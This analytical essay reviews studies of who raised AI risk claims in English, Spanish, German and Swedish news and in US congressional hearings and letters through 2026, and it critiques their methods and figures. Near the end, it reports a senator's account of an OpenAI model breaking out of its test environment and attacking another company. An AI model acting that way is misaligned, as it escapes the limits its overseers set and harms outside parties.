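In *Game changer*, Wang (2024) analysed American AI manifestos and congressional testimony from 2023 and found sharp divisions among several groups. Pro-technology groups stressed innovation and economic benefits, while pro-rights groups stressed human rights and safety. This division helps separate promoters from critics, but it groups "safety" with "human rights", although the two terms were on opposite sides of the dispute between the Future of Life Institute and DAIR.

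### Company heads in 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives among the March letter's signatories, but Roose found few signatures from the leading AI laboratories. Altman signed the May statement, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign it.

The prominent names in the 2025 launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), do not include any of the three company heads or Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter. The institute's website now dates the release to March 2026. Bengio and Russell had signed all three texts. The new names included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and the actor Stephen Fry. Bannon and Susan Rice,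 Barack Obama's former national security adviser, were both on the list. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

A likely reason the company heads signed only the extinction statement of May 2023 is that it committed them to nothing in particular. The pause would have stopped their next training runs, and the prohibition would outlaw a product that, according to the institute, many leading companies openly aim to build. Length does not explain the difference, since the 2025 demand is 30 words long, only eight more than the extinction statement. With only three cases, though, it is hard to rule out that the organisers approached different people each time. The Center for AI Safety's statement went first to a few well-known experts and then to several of the big laboratories, where some employees signed.

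After losing the companies' support, the Future of Life Institute relied more on the public. Alongside the 2025 statement, it released a poll in which 64 per cent of American respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted from 100 the 5 per cent who supported current unregulated development, which would count everyone without an opinion as an opponent. The 64 per cent figure is a better measure of support for the statement's first condition.

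## Who was quoted and who was addressed in the press after ChatGPT

The pause letter and the extinction statement came out just after AI had become a much bigger news story. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The average rose from 132 articles a month in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 in the six months after. They call this a tenfold rise in their summary, but the monthly averages show a rise of a little over sixfold.

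Researchers have counted the warnings in this coverage and, in several countries, the people quoted, but they know far less about who those people wanted to take action.

### Warnings before and after the launch

Ryazanov and colleagues analysed "semantic frames", a linguists' term for a type of situation and the roles in it. This sense of "frame" is different from a diagnosis or a remedy. In a headline about why artists are warning against AI-generated images, for example, the word "warning" signals a Warning frame, with the artists as speaker and the images as topic. Software labelled 420,155 semantic frames in 49,120 sentences about AI, published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023.

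| Semantic frame | Before ChatGPT (of 48,972) | After ChatGPT (of 371,183) | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 845 | × 3.0 |
| Risky situation | 116 | 1,644 | × 1.9 |
| Leadership (chief executives, presidents and so on) | 303 | 3,944 | × 1.7 |
| Being at risk | 110 | 1,156 | × 1.4 |
| Statement (someone says something) | 1,242 | 13,004 | × 1.4 |
| Predicament (mostly the word "problem") | 98 | 452 | × 0.6 |

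Warnings tripled as a share of all frames, and because coverage also grew, their number rose about 23-fold. The share of articles with any danger-related frame grew much less, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

A sentence about AI can contain a danger word even when AI isn't the danger, for example when software protects people from fraud. Two people therefore read 400 sentences with danger-related frames, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as AI-assisted fraud.

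Sentences describing very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent of the total by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Ryazanov and colleagues interpret this as a more general, unspecified worry about AI. But sentences that presented AI as any kind of danger doubled too. Among those sentences, the share of vague threats rose from 37 to 44 per cent for the first reader and fell from 52 to 45 per cent for the second. News sites printed many more vague warnings than before, but it is not clear that the typical warning became vaguer.

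A sentence about "AI risks" could refer to extinction, to cheating in exams or to nothing in particular, so these figures are a poor measure of claims about existential risk. The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, stayed at about 1.9 per cent (15 articles before the launch and 100 after), so these mentions grew only as fast as AI news overall. The data end one day after the extinction statement, so they include reactions to the pause letter but almost none to the statement.

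Part of the change may come from a different mix of news sites. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles came from the first six months, and the five Indian sites had published very little on AI before the launch. If stories on these sites were more alarming than those in Forbes, which had the most AI coverage before ChatGPT, the overall share of warnings would rise even if no site changed its tone.

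Ryazanov and colleagues conclude from the Statement and Leadership frames that experts and leaders became more prominent. However, they did not sort the speakers into types, and the Leadership frame can include people who are only described. One of their examples is a sentence that calls OpenAI's Sam Altman an emerging "tech titan".

### Four counts of speakers

Four other studies did classify speakers. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026) searched 2,705 texts from six Spanish newspapers for the word *riesgo* ("risk") and recorded whose view each passage expressed and who or what was in danger. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) identified the people ten German newspapers quoted or paraphrased on systems such as ChatGPT. It found 1,247 speakers in 689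 articles, counting each person once per article.

In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) classifies the writers of 74 opinion articles about AI. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examines the people quoted and mentioned in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI, but does not give the sample size.

| | Spain | Germany | Sweden | *New York Times* |
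|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2022 to November 2023 | November 2022 to April 2024 | 2000 to October 2023 | January to March 2024 |
| Unit | Voices in passages about AI risk, without journalists | People quoted on text-generating AI | Opinion articles, by author | People quoted |
| Number | 607 | 1,247 | 74 | Not given |
| Business | 30% | 30% | 20% | 67% (technology industry) |
| Science | 22% | 30% | 42% | Within the other 33% |
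| Government and politics | 36% | 12% | 19% | Within the other 33% |

The Spanish percentages leave out journalists for easier comparison with the German ones. In the original count, journalists and media outlets came first with 28.6 per cent of 850 voices, followed by government and regulators (25.6 per cent), business (21.5 per cent), and academics and other experts (15.9 per cent). Journalists' share is large because García-Orosa and colleagues counted an article's author as the voice when the author was the one describing the risk. Journalists led in Zai and colleagues' hand coding for the same reason. Lüders and colleagues counted only people whom the newspapers quoted or paraphrased.

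The unit of counting also affects the balance among other speakers. The 850 Spanish voices came from 878 passages, which suggests that coders usually assigned one voice to each passage. If an article quotes a minister on risk in four passages and an engineer in one, the minister presumably counts four times in the Spanish data, whereas each would count once in the German data.

The word "risk" probably explains much of the difference in the share of politicians. Ministers and regulators will use the word often when they discuss the risk-based AI Act. Government voices in the Spanish newspapers peaked at 50 in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The German sample also includes stories about homework, office work and song lyrics, for which journalists don't need to quote a minister. Even so, the politicians' share of 12 per cent in the German sample is surprisingly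 low for a country where parties had dominated the coverage of abortion.

The Spanish data contain at least one error. For the newspaper *El Confidencial*, the table lists 282 passages about AI risk but only 111 passages with the word "risk" in any context. The ranking of voices could still be correct, but small differences between groups are not reliable enough to interpret.

### Company scientists and "AI experts"

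In the German newspapers, 375 speakers came from business and 372 from science. But 54 of the scientists did research that depended on organisations with a stake in the outcome, such as Google DeepMind. If all 54 are counted as business speakers, business has 429 speakers (34 per cent) and science has 318 (26 per cent). Lüders and colleagues could not confirm that all 54 worked for profit-making organisations, so the true gap may be a little smaller.

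Lüders and colleagues note that earlier research usually found scientists to be the largest group of speakers in news about subjects such as stem cells or infectious diseases, so a tie with business is unusual. They suggest that companies gain a larger voice when people expect a technology to bring economic gains or losses, as with carbon capture and storage.

Lüders and colleagues also asked what kind of expertise the speakers had. About 41 per cent of those they classed as experts had practical skill in building AI systems, and most of this group worked for AI or software companies. About 25 per cent assessed the technology's effects, as lawyers, ethicists and psychologists do. Only 20 per cent studied how the systems work, and nearly all of them were scientists. They conclude that the newspapers lacked independent judgments of how the technology works.

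Practical expertise leads partly because of the coding rules. In one of their examples, Altman said that ChatGPT was very limited but good enough to mislead people about its abilities. He counts as an expert in development because he runs OpenAI, although he was assessing a product. By the same rule, a company head who warned of extinction would probably count as a technical expert. Agreement between coders on the type of expert was also good enough only for tentative conclusions.

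"Business" also covers very different people. Between July and September 2023, just over half of the business people quoted were there as users of AI or as people affected by it, and had no special knowledge of the technology. The 30 per cent business share includes both the head of OpenAI and a shop owner who writes advertisements with ChatGPT. A high business share is therefore weak evidence that the AI industry dominated the debate.

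A few people appeared repeatedly. Musk accounted for 33 of the 1,247 appearances and Altman for 32. Lüders and colleagues describe the speakers as dispersed, because 715 people appeared only once. The other 145 people, 17 per cent of the speakers, made 532 appearances, or 43 per cent of the total. "Dispersed" is accurate, but a regular reader would probably be more likely to remember the people who appeared repeatedly.

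In the *New York Times*, 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Barakat noticed that reporters called people from technology companies "AI experts" but described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". Sources from outside the industry also tended to appear as sceptics or contrarians.

A scientist at Google DeepMind would count as industry under Barakat's definition and as science under the first German one. That difference accounts for only about four percentage points in Germany, so it can't explain why the technology industry had 67 per cent in the *New York Times* while business had 34 per cent in Germany, even with company scientists included. The choice of articles may explain more. One article that Barakat discusses is about a lawsuit by X, Musk's social media company, against a group that studies online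 hate. The people quoted in such a story may not say anything about AI, whereas Lüders and colleagues kept only speakers who had made a statement about language models. The *New York Times* also covers OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as major American businesses, and business reporters quote executives. Without the number of articles, it is impossible to judge how much a few long company stories affected the result.

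### Long-term risk in opinion articles and in the news

The Swedish articles come from newspaper opinion pages, which print signed arguments by outsiders. Bruinsma and colleagues found 318 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three researchers divided these among themselves and decided whether each one's core argument concerned a long-term risk, a short-term risk or no risk. Long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios or existential threats, and short-term ones were concrete problems such as police use of unreliable facial recognition.

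| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academics together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The rows for industry, NGOs, politicians and mixed authors do not match the totals that Bruinsma and colleagues give elsewhere (15, 10, 14 and 4). The errors are small, and in both versions academics wrote 31 of the articles and no NGO or politician made long-term risk a core argument.

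The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because there are so few articles. Long-term risk was the subject of 15 per cent of all the articles. If NGOs had written about it at that rate, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of ten NGO articles would be about it. The evidence is stronger for NGOs and politicians combined, since finding none in more than 20 articles would be unlikely by chance.

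The articles also don't show that Swedish academics as a group were worried about extinction. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on long-term risk. Computer scientists appeared 15 times among the academic authors, more than any other discipline, but never on an article about long-term risk. One of the three coders, a computer scientist, had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title says that scares about AI hide the real problems. Another coder classified both articles.

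Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics, not politicians, led the Swedish debate. Their evidence supports this only for the opinion pages, because the sample excludes news sections. Professors have few other ways to reach a national audience, while a minister can call a press conference about AI and be covered in the news. The table also combines articles from before and after ChatGPT. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, mostly because of those on short-term risks, but the published figures do not show whether the mix of authors changed.

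Existential risk was more prominent in Spanish news. Of the passages that identified who or what was at risk, 27.7 per cent concerned "civilisation and humanity", 26.5 per cent individuals and 17.9 per cent the economy. The environment came last, at 0.9 per cent. The "civilisation and humanity" category is much wider than extinction, since it includes autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns as well as loss of control over superintelligent systems. Another 331 of the 878 passages, or 38 per cent, did not identify anyone or anything at risk. Passages about civilisation and humanity make up 17 per cent of all 878.

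Coverage of the AI Act looked very different. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* covers 306 items from four Spanish newspapers between January 2020 and August 2024. It assigns only 32 passages to existential or philosophical risks, compared with 277 to privacy, 199 to bias, 159 to disinformation and 135 to jobs. *El País*, *El Mundo* and *elDiario.es* were in both samples. Reporters have to mention extinction when they cover an open letter about it, but they have little reason to when they explain a law on facial recognition and data. Whether a researcher finds that the Spanish press was preoccupied with existential risk in these years therefore depends on which stories they collect.

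García-Orosa and colleagues report voices and risks in separate tables. Business supplied 183 voices and 152 passages concerned humanity, but the tables don't show how many of those 152 came from business. The Swedish table is the only one of the four that connects the type of speaker to the type of risk.

### NGOs and the public

NGOs made up 3.8 per cent of the voices in the Spanish sample, and members of the public and users of AI another 4.6 per cent. Civil society groups made up 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned in the *New York Times* sample. Civil society was rarely cited before ChatGPT too. According to *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (2022), earlier researchers had found that about 4 per cent of articles on AI in Germany and Britain cited it. That figure is a share of articles, not of voices, so it can't show whether civil society's share of voices rose or fell after ChatGPT.

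Some of the scarcity may come from the way researchers find speakers. Lüders and colleagues used software to extract people's names and discarded the names of organisations. If a newspaper writes that a consumer association wants stricter rules but names nobody from it, the association is not counted. Barakat gives a similar example from the *New York Times*, in which unnamed "civil society groups and academics" warn that competition with China could hurt efforts to regulate AI. The same article names people from the industry, so a count of named people would include only them.

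García-Orosa and colleagues looked only at passages with the word "risk", so they would have left out a digital rights group that called facial recognition discriminatory without using that word.

NGOs were more visible in Spanish stories about the AI Act. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* counts 62 passages on digital activism and 79 on corporate lobbying, a much smaller gap than the one between NGOs and business in general coverage of AI risk. *elDiario.es* often quoted groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi) and AlgorithmWatch, while *El Español* mentioned no digital rights group directly. The passage counts measure attention to a topic, so a passage that attacks a company for lobbying adds to the lobbying total even if it doesn't quote the company.

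The newspapers rarely covered activists and lobbyists in the same passage. Readers could learn that technology companies wanted lighter rules and that NGOs wanted stricter ones without seeing either side answer the other.

### Addressees

According to the AI Act study, the newspaper stories seemed to be written more for politicians, experts and interested organisations than for ordinary users, whom the law is meant to protect. The main evidence is tone. The study labelled 1,094 passages as critical and 1,056 as positive, but only 49 as educational or explanatory, and it found the vocabulary heavy with legal and technical terms.

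This judgment about the writing is reasonable, but the researchers inferred the audience from the tone and did not code it as a variable. They report that the coders agreed completely on topics and tones, but only after several rounds of discussion, so this does not show how often the coders would have agreed independently.

The finding also concerns the readers journalists wrote for, who differ from the addressees of the claims in their stories. If an NGO tells *El País* that the European Parliament should ban facial recognition in public places, the addressee is the parliament, whether the newspaper reports this in simple language or legal jargon.

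No study of AI news from late 2022 to 2024 appears to have coded the addressee claim by claim. The studies with speaker data cover the following parts of a claim:

| Study | Claimant | What AI means | Addressee | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| García-Orosa and colleagues | Yes | Type of risk | No | Roughly: who or what is at risk |
| Lüders and colleagues | Yes, with type of expertise | No | No | No |
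| Bruinsma and colleagues | Yes | Long-term, short-term or no risk | No | No |
| Barakat | Yes | No | No | No |

Larger studies do not show who made the claims or whom they addressed. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined software analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with people who work in AI. It mapped frames, such as whether developers should slow down or speed up. The interviewees found it hard to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society, so many public warnings may not name an addressee because the speaker is unsure whom to address. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the moral of each news story.

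The labels that Ryazanov and colleagues used come closest to recording whom a claim addresses, because the linguists' definition of a statement includes an "addressee". But this means whoever hears the words. If a company head tells a conference that governments should license AI, the addressee is the conference, while a claims file would list governments. Software that extracted addressees would mostly collect reporters, audiences and committees.

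The data on who was quoted do not show who was addressed either. García-Orosa and colleagues recorded 218 government voices, but a minister may be announcing a law, asking companies to act responsibly or replying to a critic. Ten of the 74 Swedish opinion articles were mainly about regulation, and most of those were presumably aimed at legislators. But that category includes both demands for new rules and criticism of the AI Act, and neither the category nor the author's profession shows whether the writer was appealing to Swedish policymakers, EU policymakers or the companies.

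A record of whom speakers addressed would have been especially useful for coverage of the pause letter, which called on both laboratories and governments. Lüders and colleagues found that in the month after its publication, German newspapers featured more people who build AI and more who assess its effects. People with no special knowledge of AI, who had been the largest group until then, fell to 15 per cent of the speakers. But the data do not show whether the newcomers repeated the demand on laboratories or turned it into a demand on governments.

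## Witnesses and legislators in the United States, 2023 to August 2026

The chair of a congressional committee, who belongs to the majority party, chooses the subject of a hearing and most of its witnesses. The committee often also frames the issue before anyone testifies. For example, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) at a hearing titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation".

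Committees do invite critics. In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on promoting "American Dominance" in AI. David Feith, a former national security official, stressed competition with China and export controls in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). Sarah Myers West spoke instead about the AI industry's risks to the economy and the public, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

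Witnesses speak to the committee, but they may want Congress, a regulator or the companies to act. Legislators' questions are harder to code because a member who asks whether AI could destroy humanity raises the idea publicly without asserting it. Coders who follow Giugni's strict rule would probably leave the question out.

### Six Senate hearings on the oversight of AI

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Three were about general rules for AI, and the other three were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. Leach marked passages of one to six lines in 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and grouped them into themes.

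| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia only | 3 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry and puts its share at ten of sixteen, but the appendix lists 21 people. Industry witnesses make up 38 per cent of that list, or 52 per cent if people with a partial tie to the industry are included and 62 per cent if former employees are too. The two higher figures include Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter. "Overwhelmingly" is therefore too strong, though the industry was clearly the largest group. Nobody on the list came from a trade union.

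Leach found three narratives that industry witnesses often used and senators repeated. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

In the second narrative, AI is inevitable, which makes some kinds of regulation look infeasible. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators that the "genie" was already out of the bottle. Blumenthal dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to the Gold Rush. Two of the three witnesses at the hearing where he said this, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter calling for a pause.

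Leach calls the third narrative "AI nationalism". Within it, strict rules look un-American as well as expensive. Rijul Gupta, head of the company Deep Media, cautioned senators against China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven tradition. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so that Congress would not hinder innovation.

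Leach argues that these ideas passed from industry to the senators, but the order of the quotations does not establish this. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third. Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforces the "Chinese system" at the first hearing, and Gupta did not give his warning until the fifth. Senators may have heard such arguments from companies elsewhere. They and the companies may also have drawn on older American ideas about technology, which Leach traces to the early internet.

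Leach writes as a critic of the industry who holds that AI models copy patterns without understanding them and that companies build them by extracting data, labour and natural resources. From that standpoint, a promise of large benefits is hype almost by definition. But many of the promises concerned future systems, and nobody can tell from the hearings alone whether they were exaggerated. Leach also treats Russell's estimate that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion as a claim about benefits, but Russell called the prize a "magnet", so he could equally have been explaining why companies find it so hard to stop.

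The study has one author, who does not mention a second coder or say how often each narrative appeared. It shows what some influential people said in one subcommittee, but not how common these ideas were there or in the rest of Congress. Some lawmakers also made a stricter proposal at the first session, suggesting that AI tools should need a licence, according to Chamber of Progress' *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*.

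By May 2025 the argument had moved further towards the industry's position. The newsletter post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes a report that Altman had reversed an earlier position and called government approval before a model's release "disastrous". According to the newsletter, Senator Ted Cruz repeatedly raised the danger of losing to China.

### Party differences

Chamber of Progress describes itself as a centre-left technology industry coalition. It says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, but it is hardly neutral, since it wrote to Blumenthal's subcommittee in the week of the first hearing to highlight AI's positive effects. Its *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) reports on 28 hearings from that year, analysed with a topic model, software that groups texts by subject. Republicans were far more likely to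 raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour.

The group also found that lawmakers began the year talking about deepfakes and a new federal agency and ended it favouring rules for specific harms in specific sectors. It presents this as a sign that Congress had learned about the technology. The later approach is close to what IBM had asked for, so another observer might attribute the change to lobbying. The published summary gives no percentages, so readers cannot judge the size of the shift or of the gap between the parties.

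Democrats also used the China frame. The senators Leach quotes, including Coons, are all Democrats. The topic model presumably also grouped calls to beat China with calls to negotiate with it.

A journalist later sorted 256 members by their overall attitude to AI, using their public statements and bills, for NOTUS's 2026 article *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of each party took the other party's usual position.

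The journalist calls the method subjective and let members object to their classification. A dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group as a result. One of them, Representative Dave Min, had said that the country might face "a revolution" if politicians did not prepare for AI's effects, but he then sent a more balanced statement about innovation and safety. The categories also don't record what worried the critics, so a member who fears extinction and a member who fears higher electricity bills both count as critical.

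### State committees

State politicians rarely wrote about catastrophic risks. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 documents, mostly research papers.

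| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

Migineishvili and colleagues give the share of state reports that mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm as 13 per cent in their text and 16 per cent in their table. The 13 per cent figure cannot be right, because two of the 18 reports would be 11 per cent and three would be nearly 17. The 16 per cent figure fits three reports, rounded down.

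The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The repository's compilers chose documents that set out to classify AI risks, which naturally list more risks than a report on how a state could use AI. State committees also had a practical reason to concentrate on discrimination, since state agencies might use biased systems. The zero is still striking because the researchers counted any explicit mention of a risk, so one sentence about AI pursuing its own goals would have been enough.

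The committees' choice of advisers may have contributed. Of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from academia and three from civic groups. But some of the best-known extinction warnings have come from company heads and academics, so a panel with this mix could easily have raised the subject. Migineishvili and colleagues don't have comparable figures for all 18 states, so they can't test whether the mix of advisers made a difference.

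### Existential risk in Congress, June 2025 to August 2026

In Congress, a few members and witnesses did raise the subject. The table breaks down five claims about severe risks from AI, four of which concern loss of control or destruction.

| | Mark Beall, June 2025 | Eli Crane, April 2026 | Bernie Sanders, April 2026 | 35 House members, May 2026 | Bernie Sanders, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
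| Form | Testimony | Question at a roundtable | Speech at a panel | Letter | Letter |
| Addressee | Congress | The invited speakers | Governments, especially those of the US and China | National Cyber Director | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
| Beneficiary | America and humanity | "Our own", perhaps humanity | Humanity | Users of American software and infrastructure | Humanity |
| What AI means | A prize and a possible catastrophe | Possible self-destruction | A technology that may escape control | A source of flaws that attackers can exploit | A technology already escaping control |
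| What should be done | Accelerate, but prepare for a treaty | Nothing stated | Cooperate across borders | Coordinate repairs and watch for sudden advances | Pause |
| Role of China | Rival and negotiating partner | None named | Partner | Adversary and likely thief | None |

Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. In his statement, published by the House, he said America was in two races with China. He wanted America to dominate the first, a commercial and military race, through "deregulation and acceleration". The second, towards superintelligence, pitted "humanity against time and our own creation", and he said no country could win it. He therefore proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing, and possibly a deal if each side could verify what the other was doing.

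A coder who allowed only one response per claim would have to record Beall as wanting either speed or restraint, and leave out the other. Giugni's rule would arguably split the testimony into two claims, since the aims differ. It is less clear that a government could separate the two races. The same companies, chips and models would presumably serve both, so accelerating one may accelerate the other, and Beall did not say where the boundary between them lay.

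The committee's whole subject was rivalry with China, but some members also talked about the safety of AI itself. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it's safe" and announced a bill to require this. Representative Jill Tokuda took from Beall's testimony that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. These remarks suggest that the chosen frame of a hearing does not fully determine what people say there.

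The two Republican chairs of the House roundtable of 16 April 2026 planned to highlight how AI dominance is crucial for national defence, according to the Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026). Burlison opened it by urging leaders to embrace AI's growing capabilities, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). In ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), Robert Atkinson, who heads the technology think tank, argued that faster productivity growth could make the American economy 22 per cent larger by 2045.

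Then Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether people in this race "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Atkinson replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. The exchange appears in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Min's website with "fears of 'destruction'" in its headline. Crane's question is the report's only clear reference to destruction by AI. Most of the worries in the report are more ordinary, such as sensitive government data, pornographic fakes and energy use.

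Beall spoke there too. The news story mentions only his warning that America could lose its competitive edge, and does not make clear whether he repeated his argument about superintelligence. Someone relying on this story alone would classify him as an advocate of competition and miss that, in his 2025 testimony, he also wanted talks with China.

### Sanders and the researchers from China

Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, convened a panel at the Capitol that gave a platform to people whom a committee on American dominance was unlikely to invite. It was held on the evening of 29 April. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance spoke from China, where it was already 30 April. The other two speakers were Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal.

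Sanders said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". This closely resembles the "runaway" package that Gamson and Modigliani found in the nuclear debate, except that Sanders proposed a remedy. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he called for international cooperation and cited nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent.

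Sanders also quoted Toner's testimony from the previous week that companies do not know whether they will be able to control the machines they create. According to a summary by CSET (2026), the centre she leads, Toner recommended ways to keep America's advantage at that hearing, which was about Chinese theft, but Sanders used her warning to argue for working with China. He also told the audience that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the existential threat. That overlooks at least the 2023 hearing with Bengio and Russell, where Blumenthal said superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

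The four speakers made different claims. Krueger put the risk above 50 per cent if governments did nothing. Zeng worried about both superintelligence and people misunderstanding today's systems, and he hoped that a future AI could be altruistic. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four thought the prominent warnings were not overstated. In Pekingnology's transcript, however, Sanders puts that question to three of them but not to Xue. He asks Xue whether international efforts have been effective, and Xue calls them fragmented.

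The wording of Xue's answer also differs between transcripts. In Pekingnology's version, he calls AI a change that "we must learn how to cope with". In *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, which he heads, he says people must learn to "embrace" it. A coder could reasonably classify the first as describing a burden and the second as describing an opportunity. In both versions, he rejects the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China and proposes that the two countries develop safety standards together.

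Critics answered with the race frame while also claiming to speak for safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to foreigners telling America how to regulate AI and said that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports Sanders' reply that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists could too. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes his position as a break with both parties, although Beall had already proposed a limited dialogue with Beijing before a House committee.

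### Letters to an official and to companies

On 13 May 2026, 35 House members from both parties wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software (Office of Rep. Bob Latta, 2026). They asked him for a plan to handle the expected surge in reports of such flaws, early access for trusted defenders and a way to detect sudden jumps in AI capabilities. They also asked for a briefing within 30 days.

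This is a security claim, not a warning of extinction. China appears as an adversary that will try to steal powerful models, so the rivalry is a reason to guard the technology, which may mean slowing its distribution. Krishnamoorthi and the chairman of the committee that had heard Beall both signed. Their request went to an official who could act on it, and it was narrower and more detailed than any made at the hearing.

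Other legislators raise both danger and competition without saying which should come first. In a transcript from the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, then mentions AI-designed pathogens, and adds, "But we still need to compete."

Sanders (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same incident. On 10 August 2026, he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted each company's promise to stop under certain conditions, and asked them to pause "in the interest of humanity". Loss of control was the letter's main subject. His earlier newspaper article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, had addressed Congress and put the threat to human control at the end of a long list of questions about jobs, privacy, loneliness, the environment and war.

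Sanders also cited an appeal by scientists at the companies for an international way to pause. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) describes what appears to be the same appeal, in which more than 1,200 employees asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. Sanders used their request to the government to support a demand on their employers. Sanders' letter does not mention China. It ends with a warning that the Senate will act if the companies do not, and in September he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

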